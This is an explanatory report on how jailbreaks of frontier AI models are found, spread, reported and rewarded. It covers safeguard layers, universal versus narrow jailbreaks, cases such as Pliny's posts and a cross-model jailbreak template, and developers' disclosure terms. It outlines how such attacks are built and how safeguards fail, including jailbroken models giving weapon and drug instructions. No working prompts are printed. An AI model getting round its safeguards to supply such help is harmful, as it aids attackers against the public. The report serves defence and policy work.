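# Disclosure norms and bug bounties for jailbreaks of frontier AI models

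## What a jailbreak is and who can use one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant to block. The models discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, which answer written requests on almost any subject. "Frontier" models are the most capable of these at any given time. Developers block only a small part of what the models could do, and the most important blocks concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

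Security researchers, hobbyists and criminals all look for ways around a model's safeguards, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. Disclosure norms are the customs and contracts that influence that decision. Bug bounties, in which a developer pays people who report flaws, also influence it. Both came to AI from software security, where they began decades earlier.

The decision matters more because developers do not expect to close every gap. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its strongest models. Ben Hayum explains why in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He writes that a model learns where to refuse from examples, so the line it learns is approximate, and someone can always find requests that fall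 on the wrong side of it.

### The layers a harmful request must pass

The first layer of defense is refusal training, in which the developer presents the model with harmful requests, many of them disguised, and reinforces answers that decline or stay on safe ground. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this layer alone, using a fixed set of hostile prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. For cyberattack prompts, the figures were 59% and 91.5%. Sol's scores are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to be hard. Astra's gain looks real, because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, though about one in twelve cyberattack prompts still worked.

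The second layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. An input classifier checks what the user typed, and an output classifier checks what the model is writing back. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains them. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden content (recipes for mustard are fine, recipes for mustard gas are not), use Claude to generate many example exchanges of both kinds, and train the classifiers on those. Anthropic then ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found that the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

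That version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Newer designs work in two steps, and Anthropic estimates that they add about 1%. A probe that uses very little compute screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that covers both sides of the conversation. OpenAI uses a similar system, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model sorts each answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.

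Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error is more common. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In June 2026, asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The margin also complicates claims to have broken a model, because a jailbreak can get past the classifier and still reach only material that was never dangerous.

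The remaining two layers, monitoring and account bans, act later. Developers review past traffic for patterns of misuse. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI gives it closer automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then apply stricter refusals to the account, cut its access to sensitive capabilities, or ban it. Its reasoning is clearest for biological weapons, where it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single harmful answer than a long series of them, and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" together to create friction. It also acknowledges that a user can spread individually harmless steps over several sessions and accounts. Someone whose jailbreak gets past the first two layers may still lose their account. A prompt that thousands of people copy is probably easier to detect this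 way than one that only its finder uses.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific forbidden behaviour, or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks many forbidden requests. If a developer forbade a model to give out any recipes, a trick that extracted only the recipe for mustard would be narrow. Text that users could put before a request for any dish, and that worked nearly every time, would be universal.

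Hayum's historical example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a passage of text from the first months of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any question to get an answer. A narrow example is a method that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 for getting Fable 5 to point out flaws in software. Anthropic called it narrow, but it still prompted a government order that led the company to suspend the model for over two weeks.

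Organisations draw the line between narrow and universal jailbreaks differently. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic required a single jailbreak to draw detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, required success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests within one field, such as chemistry. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold but requires the technique to succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. A method that succeeded on 90% of requests in each test would fail Anthropic's and pass FAR.AI's. Counts of "universal jailbreaks" from different organisations are therefore not comparable, and the definition determines who gets paid when payment requires a universal jailbreak.

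### The skilled finder and the casual user

Timm and colleagues measured how much skill helps in finding jailbreaks. They assembled 67 techniques, most of them from public sources. A program then drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. Against Grok 4.5, the random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks and the tester's set 385. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Per attempt, the tester succeeded about 12 times as often on the first model and about 26 times as often on the second. Neither approach found anything against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models may still be vulnerable to other methods, because the study left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and such attacks tend to do better against the strongest defences.

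A casual user is someone who can copy a working jailbreak but could not find one. Once a jailbreak is circulating, such a user doesn't need the tester's years of practice. Anthropic draws the same distinction in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, where "discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can get the recipe and "ease of weaponization" measures how much work and expertise it takes to use it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability, and one that is already public gets the full score. Hayum ranks spread by audience, starting with a single sophisticated team, then semi-capable groups that share methods, then an openly published technique, and finally an openly published prompt.

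A jailbreak matters more if other people can copy it. If using it takes the finder's skill at every step, the harm it can do is limited by how many people have that skill and what they want. If it works for anyone who pastes it into a chat window, the harm is limited by how many people see it, and some of them will want things the finder would never have asked for.

Copying a jailbreak prompt doesn't give someone the knowledge to judge the answer. Anthropic points out that a real attacker can check a model's instructions only by trying to follow them, and its scale for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score when only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which. Users' lack of expertise is less of a safeguard than it used to be. Earlier research found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax", but Timm and colleagues cite newer work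 in which the effect disappears as models become more capable.

The distinction between casual users and finders also depends on the tools available. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search, which needs no judgement, costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Casual users don't have it, but releasing a similar tool would let them find jailbreaks themselves.

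### One technique, several models

A jailbreak for one company's model often works on another's. The best-known figures are from 2023, when researchers built hostile prompts against two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on other models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the prompts succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Jailbreaks do not transfer that well to the best-defended models of 2026. Some of the techniques that Timm and colleagues tested raised success rates across several fields on both Grok and Gemini, others helped only in some cases, and no combination was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol.

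The idea behind a prompt usually carries over to other models better than its exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to do poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms. A patch against one prompt can therefore leave others based on the same idea working, on the same model and on a competitor's. An attacker who fails against one developer's model can also try another's.

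Whether a developer can patch a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone running a copy can also leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can interfere directly with how the model produces text. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to draft the harmful questions for its study. Reporting a jailbreak privately to the developer of an open-weight model gives it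 something to fix in the next version but does little about the current one.

### What a finder can do, and how much to publish

Someone who finds a jailbreak has four options. They can post it publicly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. They can report it privately, for instance through Anthropic's Fable 5 channel on HackerOne, a platform that handles flaw reports for many companies. They can submit it to a paid programme, which some developers run; Anthropic's early one offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Or they can keep it to use or sell, in which case, if the developer finds out, it will most likely be through its own testing and monitoring.

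Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. An embargo is the agreed period during which the parties keep the flaw from the public. A bounty is a payment that a developer offers for reporting a flaw that meets stated conditions. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids finders from revealing what they found. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. It matters because account reviewers may be unable to tell a researcher's test from misuse.

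Finders can also choose how much to publish. Revealing only that a jailbreak exists warns customers and governments and shows other finders that the search is worth their time, but gives outsiders no way to check the claim. The general technique is more useful, mainly to skilled readers, who can rebuild a working attack from it, as FAR.AI's testers did. A casual user needs the exact prompt, which on a hosted model may also stop working soonest, since it is the easiest to patch.

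The last level is the harmful output itself. Anyone can read a set of dangerous instructions without using a model, and patching the model doesn't remove copies of the text. The output is also the best proof that the jailbreak was real, so researchers who publish their evidence risk spreading the instructions. Timm and colleagues published their results with abridged transcripts and left out some details of the successful jailbreaks. They sent the full transcripts privately to the affected developers and showed frontier companies an unredacted report before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report.

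## Posting jailbreaks in public

People usually announce jailbreaks on X. They post screenshots of a model answering something it should have refused, often on the day the model is released, and other users argue about whether it counts as a jailbreak. Prompts also circulate on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only some of these posts meet the strict definition of public posting, which is publishing a working jailbreak without first giving the developer time to fix it. A screenshot shows at most that a model misbehaved once. Casual users can read the answer in it, but it won't help them get anything else out of the model.

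Some people who post jailbreaks are hobbyists using pseudonyms, and others work for companies. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, published a technique that it said got past the guardrails of every major frontier model of the time, and Tangermann covered it for general readers of the news site Futurism in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*. Criminals have less reason to publish, because those who sell tools built on jailbreaks gain nothing by giving the prompts away. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes one such seller, a Russian speaker called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

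### Why finders post

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) name attention, retaliation and the wish to force a quick fix as motives for posting jailbreaks in public. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, have both tried to report jailbreaks to developers. Their example of retaliation comes from ordinary software, where an independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They treat it as a warning of what happens when a company makes legal threats or breaks its promises.

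Many other finders post jailbreaks on X because they would rather publish than sign the NDA that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, the reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was mostly hostile. Commenters objected that participants could not speak about their findings, that they had no appeal if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything. One commenter who worked on this sort of problem still thought the NDA was a lot to ask.

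Some people also post jailbreaks because they enjoy it. Pliny the Liberator, the best-known poster, told VentureBeat that he loved finding new jailbreaks and that his favourite was of Claude Opus, because the model was so creative and funny once jailbroken. The interview, *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, dates from the period of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

### Pliny the Liberator

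Pliny is anonymous. By the summer of 2025 he had spent about a year and a half breaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. According to *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a post on a personal blog, he had no background in software engineering and has taken short contracts as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to the same post, TIME put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave him an unconditional grant.

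In early August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019, and presented them as resistant to jailbreaks. Within hours Pliny announced on X that he had broken them. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Pliny's screenshots showed instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Alongside the release, OpenAI had opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for researchers anywhere to find and report new risks in the models. Gülen thought Pliny had probably hurt his chances of a prize by publishing instead of submitting privately.

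It is hard to say what harm public posting did here. These were open-weight models, so a private report could only have helped with later ones. OpenAI had also prepared for the safeguards to fail by running what it called worst-case fine-tuning, further training meant to show how dangerous the models could become in biology and cyberattacks. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. On that reasoning, OpenAI had already decided it could accept the worst behaviour of a jailbroken gpt-oss. This applies only to open-weight models that stay under such thresholds.

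Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but is available only to approved users. Pliny soon claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards on cyberattack and chemistry topics. He later published what he described as Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Anthropic has not confirmed that the text is genuine.

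VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply to SecurityWeek. Anthropic said a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something high-risk. It said some of the outputs Pliny shared had not come from Fable 5 and others contained general information that was already public. It also said it had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its strongest safeguards. VPNCentral does not report the source of the outputs that did not come from Fable 5. They may have come from a weaker Claude model, because Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to one, and a user could easily miss the switch.

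In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the restriction meant to keep the model from creating cyberattacks had failed within days. Anthropic and the people who announce jailbreaks seem to be counting different things. A model that discusses a forbidden topic after first refusing is enough for an announcement on X, whereas Anthropic counts only a classifier failure that produces something an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. Readers of a post like Schneier's cannot tell which of these happened.

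Matthias Urlichs, one of Schneier's readers, thought the episode meant little because Pliny appeared to have needed all his techniques and a great deal of experience, and the vast majority of users could not do the same. That is a fair point about finding a jailbreak, but copying a published one doesn't take the same skill.

### Keeping a technique back

The government order that took Fable 5 offline in June concerned the narrow technique from Amazon's researchers, not Pliny's posts. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone to comply. Anthropic complained, in a statement quoted on a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

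On 24 July 2026, Pliny said that he had a technique that worked on all the leading models but would not publish it, partly because he feared more model bans. The fear was realistic, because in June a government had taken a model away from all its customers over a technique that its developer considered trivial. His reason was also unusual, since people generally object to posting jailbreaks because of what others might do with the prompts.

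Barton-Cooper, who also had a jailbreak that worked across many developers' models, published the results but withheld the prompt. The jailbreak, described in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (2026), began in safety research as a prompt for generating practice data for a monitoring system. In September 2025, it took only a few hours to turn that prompt into a template that accepted any harmful request. The original plan was to release the code with the prompt included, so the jailbreak nearly became public by accident. Barton-Cooper later ran it on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about cyberattacks and weapons. It succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. Only Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the recent Anthropic models never gave a fully harmful answer.

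The post only outlines the method, and Barton-Cooper worried that even this might be enough for someone to rebuild it. The post went ahead for three reasons. Every component was already in the published literature. The results by model were useful to people working on defences, and showed the public that an old kind of attack still worked. The template, which was the most dangerous part, would go only to the affected labs, though AI safety institutes could ask for the unredacted version.

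Some of the developers fixed the problem. Others released new frontier models without addressing it. Meanwhile, Pliny independently developed a similar jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.2 and published it. Barton-Cooper's version came slightly earlier. Keeping it private stopped people from copying that prompt, but the idea behind it became public anyway.

### When the developer does not answer

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the developer of Grok, tells people in its bounty rules to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper privately reported a universal jailbreak to that address and attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described this publicly in August 2026 and named the company, but did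 not publish the prompt.

A developer that doesn't reply to a report may still act on it. In later tests, Grok models resisted this jailbreak much better than they had in the autumn of 2025. Barton-Cooper thinks SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, though the company has not confirmed this. Finders can't tell an unannounced fix from an ignored report, so they may go public when a fix is already under way.

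A finder may also be dissatisfied after a developer responds. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a complaint from a researcher who worked with the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In July 2026 the researcher described seven ways of jailbreaking large language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic received a report of those two and marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing in November, the researcher tried one of them again with the same prompts and, by this account, it still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not answer messages about it. This is a second-hand report of one side's story, but if it is accurate, it weakens the usual case for waiting to publish, which depends on the developer using the time to make a lasting fix.

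### The case for posting

The objection to posting is that a working prompt reaches casual users before the developer has fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people with bad intentions can use the time before a patch to collect dangerous information, which they keep afterwards. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to use jailbreaks to troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. How much a few days of access would help an attacker depends on the harm. One good answer may be enough for someone who wants a recipe for an incendiary device. But if, as OpenAI assumes, someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, a prompt that stops working within a week would not help them much.

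Posters reply that public pressure gets flaws fixed, and the record of private reporting gives them some support. Developers who knew about Barton-Cooper's jailbreak still shipped models that were vulnerable to it, and a company can ignore an email more easily than a prompt its users are sharing. But Pliny's experience is poor evidence that pressure works. He told VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. When people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could get it working again with a few retries or a couple of changed words. According to Gülen, the approach Pliny used on gpt-oss in 2025 was basically the one he had already used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If so, his earlier posts had not led OpenAI to block the general method, and anyone could copy it in the meantime.

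Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with every request made using Barton-Cooper's template, while three newer Claude models complied with none. Barton-Cooper attributes the change to better safety training combined with external safeguards such as classifiers. Embarrassment over jailbreaks posted on X may have encouraged Anthropic to pay for those safeguards, but that is a guess about the company's motives. Even if it is right, it would justify publicising how often a model fails but wouldn't require releasing the prompt.

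Posting also lets outsiders check what developers claim. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss performed about as well on standard jailbreak tests as its earlier model o4-mini, but one outsider got around the safeguards in hours. Without people like Pliny, customers and governments would hear mainly from the developers, who grade reported jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack.

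This is a good argument for outside testing, but a tester can publish a jailbreak's success rate on each model without publishing the prompt, as FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper both did. Readers then learn which developers have weak safeguards, and casual users don't get a prompt they can paste. However, readers have to trust the tester, whereas anyone can try a posted prompt. AI safety institutes that see the unredacted material could partly solve this by repeating the tests and publishing their findings. Screenshots allow neither check, which is why the dispute over Fable 5 made no progress.

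Some finders publish for credit, a less noble motive but a legitimate one. Their work is skilled and often unpaid, and a public reputation can bring grants and contracts, as it did for Pliny. But the rewards favour speed. A jailbreak makes news when it appears hours after a launch, when the developer has had the least time to respond and curiosity about the model is highest. A finder who reports privately and publishes after a fix can still get the credit, though with a smaller audience. An NDA with no end date removes that option, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow a high-level account once the developer has repaired the flaw.

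It is less clear how the public would use a warning. A business that has built a product on a model can add its own checks or switch to another supplier. An ordinary user can do very little, and the people at risk from a chemical weapon may never have used the model. Governments can act on a warning, though judging by the Fable 5 order, they may act more broadly than the finder would like. None of these audiences needs the jailbreak prompt to understand that a model is vulnerable, and officials who want proof can get it privately.

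A few harmless examples are weak evidence that a universal jailbreak is safe to post, because anyone who copies the prompt can ask a different question. Anthropic said that some of the Fable 5 examples contained only general information from public sources, and a poster could argue that if this was true of all of them, publishing them did no harm. An expert biologist at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed some of the biology answers that Barton-Cooper's template had drawn from Gemini and Grok. The technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the models had still given extensive, actionable detail on topics with a particularly high risk of misuse.

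Errors in the output are less of an obstacle in cyberattacks. Bad code usually fails quickly and without loss to the attacker, and Barton-Cooper notes that an attacker can cause serious harm without special equipment or practical laboratory skill. It is therefore harder to defend posting a jailbreak for cyberattacks by arguing that its output is unreliable.

Finally, a poster might argue that someone else would find the jailbreak anyway. The overlap between Pliny's work and Barton-Cooper's supports this, as does a more recent case. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to attack it. Keeping a prompt private will therefore do little to stop a skilled team from finding a jailbreak. But casual users still depend on somebody else to supply one, either free on X or, like Trim's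 customers, as part of a product.

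## Reporting a jailbreak privately to a developer

Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants it fixed, without a bounty or an NDA, first has to work out where to report it. Many software companies publish a page explaining how to report a security flaw and what will happen next. AI companies are less likely to publish one, and many of those that do don't cover jailbreaks.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for ways to report flaws at 264 companies that build AI products, from frontier developers to makers of data-science tools. They found none at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Such policies mostly accepted reports of model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers (90%), and of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read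 (71%). Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. That percentage must represent a small number of companies, since so few mention AI flaws, and some developers have opened new programmes since. The researchers also reviewed 320 recorded AI incidents involving these companies. Most involved harmful content, which is what a jailbreak produces, whereas the companies concentrated on technical flaws.

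### What each developer offers

Anthropic's main bounty programme on HackerOne is for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and the May 2026 terms exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations and harmful content. People who find a jailbreak are supposed to email a separate address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce it. The address has changed at least once; in 2024, Anthropic asked people to send unpaid reports of safety problems to a user-safety mailbox.

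The other, newer unpaid route is a HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened after Fable 5 came back online in the summer of 2026. It covers only cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without signing an NDA, finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to report the same jailbreak to other developers. Someone who gets nerve agent instructions out of Fable 5, for example, has to use the email address or apply to the paid programme, which requires an NDA.

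Along with the programme, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop, which finders can use to judge whether a report is worth sending. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic also intends to block high-risk tasks that security professionals perform legitimately, such as writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It blocks many low-risk tasks only as part of the safety margin and does not regard them as highly concerning, so a technique that unlocks only those tasks will probably not impress the reviewers. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, so what Pliny published as Fable 5's system prompt would not have counted either, whether or not it was genuine.

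Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of outside pressure. After the government order in June, the company needed to show a credible process. There has been no comparable pressure over chemical or biological weapons, where the harm could be worse, and those jailbreaks still fall under the NDA. The timing supports their explanation. Another, more ordinary explanation is that security researchers already expect to publish what they find. Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That view is much harder to defend for a method of extracting weapon recipes.

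OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that its older security bounty doesn't cover (OpenAI, 2026). It covers flaws such as ways to hijack one of OpenAI's agents with planted text or to evade an account ban, but not jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI invites researchers to apply to private campaigns when it runs them. It will consider other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A universal jailbreak for weapons questions opens such a path, but it's less clear that it has such steps, because OpenAI might have to retrain a classifier, and other prompts built on the same idea might still work afterwards. A jailbreak that only makes the model rude, or that yields what a search engine would, doesn't qualify.

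Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products because it thinks jailbreaks are unsuited to a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe or as a harmful action, but gets no acknowledgement and no way to track the complaint. The alternative is a form for legal complaints, where the user explains why the content was unlawful in their country and Google warns that it may do nothing. Both options deal with one bad answer at a time, and neither has a place to describe the technique behind a universal jailbreak.

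SpaceXAI excludes model problems from its bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, which Barton-Cooper used. Meta excludes jailbreaks and model content from its programme, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no other way to report them to Meta.

These differences hardly show up in the best-known public scorecard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose expert panel grades developers' safety practices, looked at disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 index. In the broader category of risk assessment, it gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grades don't show that an outsider can report a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic without an NDA but has only a thumbs-down button for reporting one to Google.

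### What to send, and what comes back

Anthropic's bounty programme requires steps that its staff can reproduce and a working demonstration, and Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. A jailbreak report also needs a success rate, because models answer differently from one attempt to the next. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a standard form. The finder would name the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies that it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder would also state how often the bad answer appears, which would let the developer tell a fluke from a technique that works nine times out of ten.

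Longpre and Appel also explain why an email address is a poor substitute for a reporting system. With email, the finder can't easily stay anonymous while answering the developer's questions about reproducing and fixing the flaw, and reports are hard to sort. Platforms such as HackerOne are designed to handle these problems. Anonymity matters more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws because the evidence is often a transcript in which the finder asks for something dangerous.

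On HackerOne, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, evaluate them promptly and try to keep the finder informed. These promises may not cover messages sent to the jailbreak address, because they appear in the terms of a programme that excludes jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI about chemical weapons guidance drew only an automated reply, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone read it. Academics had similar trouble with AI companies before jailbreaks became common. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt several commercial language systems. Boucher's team reported the problem but got little response, and most providers had not fixed it at the time.

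Finders with good contacts do better, but their influence is still limited. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that "labs listen" to them, but that the labs dispute how serious a finding is, decide on their own when to update the safeguards and don't guarantee to act on it. The two have also had to approach staff on the relevant teams personally to get findings noticed, which an independent researcher who knows nobody at the company can't do.

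### When the finder may publish

Anthropic states that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but its detailed terms are stricter. Finders should not reveal a flaw's details, or even its existence, to the public or any third party until Anthropic gives written permission. There is no deadline after which they may disclose it without permission. Finders may still report similar flaws in other companies' products, so someone with a cross-model jailbreak can tell OpenAI that GPT is vulnerable, though perhaps not that Claude is too.

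Anthropic's earlier wording was slightly more generous. For a separate disclosure programme that it closed in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) promised to "collaborate expeditiously" with finders on publishing safely, and asked them to report a shared flaw to each affected company. The current terms omit that promise, and they allow finders to report shared flaws to the other companies rather than asking them to. The changes may only be tidying, but a finder who waits months for written confirmation can no longer cite a promise to act quickly.

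If a developer offers no disclosure terms, no reporting agreement prevents the finder from publishing. But the finder also has nobody to agree a date with and no way to know when a fix is in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave waited about ten months before naming SpaceXAI, far longer than the few months they give as the usual embargo in software. Someone less patient, or less worried about chemical weapons, might have published within weeks and argued, with some justification, that the developer had had its chance to respond.

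### Transluce's deadline

Some research groups that test models regularly have written their own disclosure rules because they can't negotiate every finding from scratch. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy first divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely seen as undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it for meaningful help in causing concrete harm in the near term. It must also have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce thinks most weaknesses in a model's safeguards fail this test, but it counts the most severe ones as vulnerabilities, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that give access to dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.

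Everything else is a behavioural flaw, such as flattering users, manipulating them or handling mental health badly. Transluce treats these flaws differently because secrecy may do harm. Attackers gain little from learning that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, but parents and patients who know about it could choose another product. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether keeping quiet would make the public safer.

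When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it normally tells the developer before the public. If the system is already publicly available, Transluce will generally wait no longer than 60 days after notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. Anthropic's terms give the company more control over the date, because a finder must wait for permission to disclose.

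Sixty days may be longer than a developer needs to fix a jailbreak of a hosted model. Anthropic took about two weeks to train a classifier against the technique that Amazon found in Fable 5. For an open-weight model, which the developer can't patch, no waiting period would be long enough. Transluce deals with this by allowing itself to withhold anything that would mainly help attackers, and says this is likely to apply to flaws in open-weight models. It may publish that a jailbreak exists and give the details only to the developer. It may also keep back some attack prompts to check later whether the developer fixed the underlying problem or only blocked the reported examples.

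Transluce may also skip the advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to adopt such a policy, since those without one may first hear of a flaw from the press. The threat is more credible for behavioural flaws than for universal jailbreaks. If Transluce had found Barton-Cooper's jailbreak and skipped the notice to SpaceXAI, the company would have had no chance to fix it, and the people at risk from a chemical weapon would have been no safer. If Transluce had also withheld the prompt as too dangerous to publish, the outcome would have been much the same as if it had kept the jailbreak to itself.

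### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI systems. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in their evaluations. According to Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, the lab also presented the Forum's launch event, where the Forum planned to release a new standard for evaluations.

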